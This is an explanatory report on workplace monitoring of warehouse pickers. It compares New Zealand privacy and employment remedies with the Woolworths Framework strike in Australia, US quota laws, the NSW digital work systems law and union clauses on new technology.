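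The 2026 amendments reduced what a worker can win. If her actions contributed to the situation, she can no longer get her job back or compensation for humiliation, but she may still recover lost wages. If those actions amounted to serious misconduct, she gets nothing. Going to the toilet should not count against her, but ignoring an instruction to record her absences might, even if the warning was unfair. It is unclear how tribunals will treat such a case.

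The practice Courtney alleges, a supervisor following a worker to the toilet, would be the hardest to defend. The supervisor is seeking information about where the worker is going, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner treats seeking out information as collecting it. Routinely following people to the toilet would probably be unreasonably intrusive, because an employer can ask about a long absence later and in private. It could also breach the health and safety duty if it made people afraid to go. Going to look for someone who felt faint, or who had been missing for an hour, would be quite different.

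An employer might respond that nobody wrote anything down, or that the supervisor only walked as far as the corridor. These points could affect how serious a tribunal thought the practice was, but they would not make it fair. The locker-room case offers the worker some support because the Commissioner treated the toilet area as more private than the changing area. No published New Zealand ruling appears to cover a supervisor following workers to the toilet to save time.

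### Getting the records and making a complaint

Each worker can ask the company for the personal information it holds about them, and the company generally has 20 working days to respond. A picker could request her scan times, performance rates, gap reports and any notes supervisors had made about her absences. She would usually not be given her colleagues' scores. She might not get the engineered standard either, because a general formula is not information about her.

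She could also ask the company to correct a misleading entry. If it refused, she could have it attach her explanation, for example that the gap was a toilet visit. The explanation would protect her from a false suspicion of slacking, but it would also put the visit on her record.

Requests from even 20 members could show whether the company records gaps by name and whether supervisors write down reasons for them. This would be much better evidence than anything either side has made public. If the company refused without good reason, the Privacy Commissioner could order it to hand over the information. Financial Advice NZ's *Privacy Act 2020* (2022) lists a fine of NZ$10,000 in connection with such orders. That is small for a national retailer, but a refusal would also look bad during bargaining.

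A worker with a complaint about monitoring would normally start with a manager or the company's privacy officer, then go to the Commissioner. A union can complain on a member's behalf, as one did in the locker-room case. Unresolved complaints can go to the Human Rights Review Tribunal, which can award damages. The worker usually has to show that the breach caused harm. The New Zealand Post worker did this by showing that the breach had upset him.

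Since May 2026, organisations have also generally had to notify people when collecting information about them from someone else, according to Mondaq's *New Zealand adds new information privacy principle*. If a supervisor asked a worker how often a colleague went to the toilet, the company might have to tell the colleague, unless an exception applied.

A worker can instead challenge an unfair warning or dismissal at the Employment Relations Authority, but must normally raise the grievance with the employer within 90 days. By the November protest, it would have been too late to raise a new grievance about a reprimand from March 2026, when Courtney says she began pursuing the issue, unless the worker had a good reason for the delay. Labour-hire workers can bring a grievance against their agency and ask to add the company that directed their work to the case. Anyone can report problems with toilet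 access to WorkSafe.

### Whether AI at work needs its own rules

New Zealand has no separate law for AI at work. *AI and Privacy in New Zealand*, by the law firm Bell Gully, describes the government's approach as "light touch", with a preference for existing laws. One advantage is that an employer cannot avoid the privacy principles by arguing that its scanners are not AI. But these laws mostly let workers object only after an employer has chosen a system, and they do not require the employer to redeploy someone whose work is taken over by a machine.

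Unions have tried to fill some of these gaps through bargaining, using model clauses such as those in the 2025 handbook on AI for union organisers. A clause at The Warehouse Group could require the company to consult before buying a system, exclude toilet visits from performance scores, and offer retraining before any redundancy. This would not require a change in the law, but the company would have to agree.

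## Protections that warehouse workers have won elsewhere

Warehouse workers in other countries have won limits on how employers can punish slow work, some by striking and some through new laws. They have had less success in stopping employers from measuring their speed, or in securing other jobs when machines take over their work. The most useful comparison is a 2024 dispute at Woolworths' distribution centres in Australia.

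### The Framework at Woolworths

In early 2024 Woolworths' distribution arm, Primary Connect, introduced the Coaching and Productivity Framework, which workers called "the Framework". The company already had engineered standards for picking, but had not enforced its goal of a 100% score. Workers said that under the Framework they could face discipline for scoring below 100%. The Framework was to cover 15 distribution centres and about 8,000 permanent workers, according to Kelly's article in InDaily.

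A worker who missed the target might first get a "tap on the shoulder" from a manager. The company could then announce coaching as part of a 12-week performance programme. During coaching, a manager watched the worker's movements and compared them with a checklist. One worker told Kelly it felt degrading to be followed around by someone with a clipboard. In The New Daily's *Woolworths workers strike over wages and 'stopwatch' system*, Dario Mujkic of the United Workers Union, which represented the workers, said a worker who stayed below the target would get one warning, then another, and could lose the job in as little as 12 weeks.

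Primary Connect replied that it had developed the Framework "with safety as an inherent component". It said the standard was the time a person with reasonable skill and effort would need, working at a safe pace they could keep up for a whole shift. It also said it allowed for rest breaks, unavoidable delays and other gap times, and exempted workers who could not meet the standard because of pregnancy, disability or injury.

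This is a reasonable defence of the standard but a weaker defence of the 100% rule. A pace that is safe for a typical trained worker can be too fast for some colleagues, or for the same worker when the aisles are crowded. A striker named Jacob told The New Daily that he woke up wondering whether he could hit 100% that day. Workers also told Kelly that they skipped breaks to keep up, which would defeat the purpose of building rest into the standard. These accounts come from one side of the dispute, and neither side backed its safety argument with injury rates from before and after the change.

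Union members first filed more than 2,200 individual disputes with the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, according to *WORKERS ON STRIKE OVER SAFETY CONCERNS*, an article on OHS Reps, a union website for safety representatives. The article says that nothing positive came of the disputes. But Woolworths put the Framework on hold that year after they began, so they may have delayed its use.

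### Seventeen days on strike

On 21 November 2024, more than 1,500 workers walked out of three distribution centres in Victoria and one in New South Wales. They wanted Woolworths to abolish the Framework and pay everyone at least A$38 an hour. Supermarket shelves were soon empty in both states.

After two weeks of the strike, the company had lost an estimated A$50 million in sales, O'Neill (2024) reported in *Woolworths workers stand up to ‘oppressive’ AI framework*. By the end of the 17-day strike, the loss was A$140 million, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. *Surveillance Creep* (2026), by Farthing, Sacher and colleagues, describes the A$140 million as a hit to profits. If it was lost sales, like the earlier figure, the loss of profit would have been smaller, because the company did not have to buy all the goods it failed to sell.

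Woolworths also went to the Fair Work Commission, arguing that the union was failing to bargain in good faith because pickets were blocking staff who wanted to return to work. The law firm Moray & Agnew's account of the case, *Woolworths Group Limited T/A Woolworths Group Limited v United Workers’ Union*, says the union had not answered the company's letters about the picket. The Commission told the workers to stop blocking the sites. The two sides reached a deal on the weekend of 7 December.

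The workers at The Warehouse Group have less leverage. A supermarket that runs out of milk loses the sale that day, while a customer who wants a garden chair may come back for it next week. The Australian strike also involved about five times as many people as the Auckland and Christchurch protests, and had no end date. However, a general retailer depends heavily on Christmas, and the New Zealand workers protested six weeks before it.

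### The clause that ended the strike

The union said the deal ended automatic punishment for workers whose measured speed fell behind. It also said the new clause would acknowledge that not everybody can pick at 100%.

The *Melbourne South Regional Distribution Centre Enterprise Agreement 2024*, published by the Fair Work Commission, covers one of the sites that went on strike. A manager signed it on 18 December. It says that Woolworths will not discipline anyone "solely" for missing the engineered standard, provided they are working to the best of their ability. It defines this as following the trained method, which includes attending training, operating machinery safely and efficiently, and making a reasonable effort to meet expectations while "minimising excessive gaps". The protection does not cover workers on probation, or assessments of whether someone can do the essential parts of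 the job.

A slow picker who follows the method now has a good defence against a warning. If the company warns her anyway, she can take the dispute through several levels of management to the Fair Work Commission, which can make a binding decision. Under the Framework, her score alone could have started the process that leads to dismissal.

The clause would help less with the complaint at The Warehouse Group, because it does not mention toilets or specify how long a gap must be to count as excessive. A worker with a bladder condition might meet the standard between toilet visits and still have to persuade a manager that the visits were not excessive gaps. To prevent this, a New Zealand clause would need to state that time in the toilet never counts as a gap.

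Woolworths can also keep measuring every worker. For this reason, the socialist website WSWS (2024) called the changes "token modifications" that would do nothing to protect workers from demands to speed up. This goes too far, since whether a worker keeps her job does not depend only on whether the company times her. But the critics were right that the union demanded the Framework's abolition and settled for a limit on how managers could use it.

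The strikers did better on pay. The Melbourne South agreement raises pay by 4.5%, 4% and 3.83% over three years. In August 2026, the hourly rate reached A$39 for skilled workers and A$37.72 for those on the entry-level rate. The entry-level figure was just short of what the union had wanted for everyone from the start.

The Framework's status since then is less clear. *Woolworths' dilemma* (2025), a business-school case study, reports that the company paused it while deciding whether to abolish or change it. Farthing and colleagues wrote about it in the past tense in March 2026. Neither source gives the number of workers who have received warnings under the new rules or shows whether injuries have fallen. The Melbourne South agreement runs until the end of August 2027, when the union can negotiate over the exceptions again.

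Several reports called the Framework an AI system, and Courtney described the monitoring at The Warehouse Group the same way. Farthing and colleagues say that AI generated the picking instructions in the headsets. The clause limits what managers may do with a score, however the company produces it, so no one has to settle whether the system is AI. Workers First Union could seek a similar clause without having to prove that anything at The Warehouse Group is AI.

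### Quota laws in the United States

California was the first American state to regulate warehouse quotas. Its law, Assembly Bill 701, took effect in January 2022 and applies to employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. It defines a quota as a speed or number of tasks required in a set period, which workers may be disciplined or otherwise penalised for missing.

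Employers must give each worker a written description of every quota that applies to them and the penalty for missing it. A worker who believes a quota violates the rules on breaks, toilets or safety can ask for the last 90 days of their own speed data, and the employer must provide it within 21 days. If the employer punishes the worker within 90 days of such a request, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise.

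The law also bans quotas that prevent workers from using the toilet, and counts a reasonable time to walk there and back as part of the visit. It does not require employers to subtract toilet visits from the time worked. If a Californian employer disciplined the picker in the earlier example for scoring 97.3%, she could argue that only her toilet visits had kept her below 100%, but the employer could point to the allowance in its standard. The law would therefore help her most if the allowance was small or the employer enforced a target for each task.

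State officials enforce the law, and workers can also go to court to stop a violation. In June 2024, California's Labor Commissioner announced fines of about US$5.9 million against Amazon, or US$100 for each of 59,017 violations, for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed, saying that it had no fixed quotas and judged individuals over a long period against the rest of their site. The Commissioner said the law was meant to cover exactly this kind of comparison between workers.

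This disagreement shows a weakness in laws that rely on disclosure. An employer can write down a target of 400 items an hour, but when it ranks workers against each other, nobody knows the passing score until the shift is over. The fines were for missing paperwork, so they do not show whether the ban on quotas that prevent toilet visits has changed how anyone works.

New York and Minnesota brought in similar laws in 2023, followed by Washington in 2024 and Oregon in 2025. Minnesota went further than California on injuries by requiring officials to investigate any warehouse whose injury rate is at least 30% above the industry average, even if no worker has complained.

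### The New South Wales law on digital work systems

New South Wales, where one of the Woolworths strike sites is, has treated the issue as one of workplace safety. Its parliament passed a law on digital work systems on 12 February 2026. SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*, a summary by the state's safety regulator, defines such a system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". An ordinary warehouse management system that assigns picking tasks would almost certainly qualify, even if the employer says its scanners are not AI.

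NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* will require employers to make sure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that digital work systems do not endanger workers' health and safety. The things they must consider when software allocates work include unreasonable workloads, unreasonable measures of performance, excessive monitoring and unlawful discrimination. The bill does not mention toilets or define "excessive", so inspectors and courts will have to decide whether a report that flags every six-minute gap is excessive monitoring.

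The law strengthens the powers of union officials who hold a safety entry permit, rather than giving every worker a copy of the targets, as California's does. According to SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines*, permit holders can already inspect any work system relevant to a suspected breach. But that right is of little use for a computer system if nobody has to log in or explain what is on the screen. Under the law, permit holders who suspect a breach will be able to require the employer to help them access and inspect the system, after giving between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice.

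An inspection of this kind could settle much of the argument at The Warehouse Group by showing an official which gaps the system reports to supervisors and whether it records reasons for them. New Zealand workers can request their own records, but those might not show how the system is set up.

The Australian law is still untested because its main duties had not taken effect by mid-2026. The inspection power cannot start until at least a month after the regulator publishes guidelines on its use, and the regulator was still consulting on them. The law firm Holding Redlich expects enforcement to begin with education and improvement notices, which order an employer to fix a problem. It also says the regulator has committed to hiring about 20 specialist inspectors whose work will include digital systems.

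Employers' advisers worry about cost and timing. The law firm Lander & Rogers warns that businesses may have to change their IT, purchasing and record-keeping, and that a system used in several places may fall under different privacy laws. Privacy would be a problem if an official's search brought up the records of hundreds of workers who had not complained. The guidelines could reduce this problem, for example by having the employer demonstrate the system with the names hidden.

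The Australian Institute of Health and Safety, a body for safety professionals, called the bill "fundamentally flawed" in *CALLS FOR NSW GOVERNMENT TO RETHINK NEW DIGITAL SAFETY LAWS FOR WORKPLACES* (2026) because it singled out technology and ignored what the institute considers the root cause, poor work design. The institute has a point, since a supervisor with a stopwatch can also set an unsafe pace. But software can set the same pace for thousands of people at once, and workers and inspectors may be unable to find out what that pace is without access to the software.

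Other governments are still deciding what to do. ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026) reports that a review of Australia's model safety laws, released in October 2026, recommended a national AI strategy that would cover surveillance and work intensity. According to CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *CWU response to government consultation on workplace monitoring technologies* (2026), the British government has been consulting on workplace monitoring, and postal and telecoms workers' representatives have told it that the technology damages trust and health.

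### Clauses on new technology

None of these laws guarantees work to workers replaced by robots, the protection Courtney has stressed most, so unions have had to bargain for it.

Some of the strongest clauses belong to American hotel workers. In 2018, when contracts covering nearly 100,000 of its members were about to expire, the union UNITE HERE asked for a procedure that would apply to any technology an employer brought in later, rather than negotiating over each new device. Harrison (2026), in *UNITE HERE report shows workers can take on tech giants and win*, says that employers must now give up to six months' notice, explain what the technology does and negotiate before using it. Marriott workers went on strike for more than 100 days to win this. About two-thirds of the union's members now have such rights.

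The Woolworths agreement at Melbourne South also covers new technology, but more weakly:

| | Woolworths, Melbourne South | UNITE HERE hotel contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | As soon as practicable after a definite decision | Up to six months before use |
| Workers' say | Consultation | Negotiation before use |
| Retraining | Company must discuss it if the change requires it | Employer pays |
| Other work | Company must discuss ways to avoid dismissals | New jobs stay under the union contract, and displaced workers have recall rights |
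| Redundancy pay | 4 to 16 weeks' pay after a year's service | Severance protection |
| Monitoring | No discipline solely for missing the standard | Employer must negotiate over new software |

At Melbourne South, the company has to consult only after it has made a definite decision. New Zealand law already requires earlier consultation when jobs are at risk, so Workers First Union would gain little by copying the Australian wording.

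The hotel contracts come closer to what Courtney wants. If The Warehouse Group had to keep the new jobs under the union agreement, it could not fill the picking robot's stations with labour-hire workers on worse terms. Recall rights would give dismissed members priority when a job opened up, but neither agreement guarantees that there will always be a job.

Harrison's examples suggest that the procedure can work. Delivery drivers at a technology company turned a monitoring system into a safety programme that used coaching and joint workload reviews instead of discipline. Housekeepers in Las Vegas used data they had gathered themselves to win back the right to plan their room-cleaning order. But these examples come from a report that the union helped to publish, and the union would have had little reason to include its failures.

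Melbourne South also has a committee of managers and elected union delegates that meets every month to review the hours worked by permanent, casual and agency staff and to discuss changes at the site. At The Warehouse Group, these figures would show whether temporary workers were replacing permanent stock counters. Scoop's *A Long Fight* reports that Woolworths' New Zealand supermarket workers, who belong to the same union, ratified an agreement that includes a similar working group on safe staffing, which meets quarterly. Reaching that agreement took more than twenty days of bargaining and the workers' first national walkout.

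### What such clauses would cost the employer

Six months' notice of a large robot might not delay a retailer that is trying to cut its distribution costs. Someone has to design, build and test the installation, so the company usually knows about the robot long before switching it on and could give notice when ordering it. If the notice period did delay a machine that would save NZ$1 million a year, the six-month wait would cost the retailer NZ$500,000. Software updates arrive regularly and many are trivial, so a sensible clause would cover only those that affect jobs, targets or discipline.

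Fixed notice periods can also be inflexible. While the Australian supermarket group Coles was automating its distribution centres over five years, it disagreed with the United Workers Union about a promise of 16 weeks' notice. In the Fair Work Commission case *United Workers' Union v Coles Group Supply Chain Pty Ltd* (2024), they disputed whether Coles could give less notice to workers it did not need until a site's last day. Employers have reason to want flexibility because warehouses close in stages, but workers who expected four months to find another job have just as much reason to object.

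A guarantee of redeployment could be the most expensive promise. Keeping a stock counter on for a year with nothing useful to do would cost The Warehouse Group about NZ$63,000 at its advertised rate, while twelve weeks' redundancy pay would cost about NZ$14,500. Redeployment would add less cost if the company had real vacancies, because it would have to pay somebody to fill them anyway. The two sides could therefore agree that displaced members get first choice of any vacant job they could learn within, say, three months, and redundancy pay if there is none.

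The Woolworths scale would be a poor model for that pay. It rises to 16 weeks at nine years' service, then drops to 12 weeks from the tenth year on. Under those terms, a picker with 25 years at The Warehouse Group would receive four weeks' less pay than a colleague with nine.
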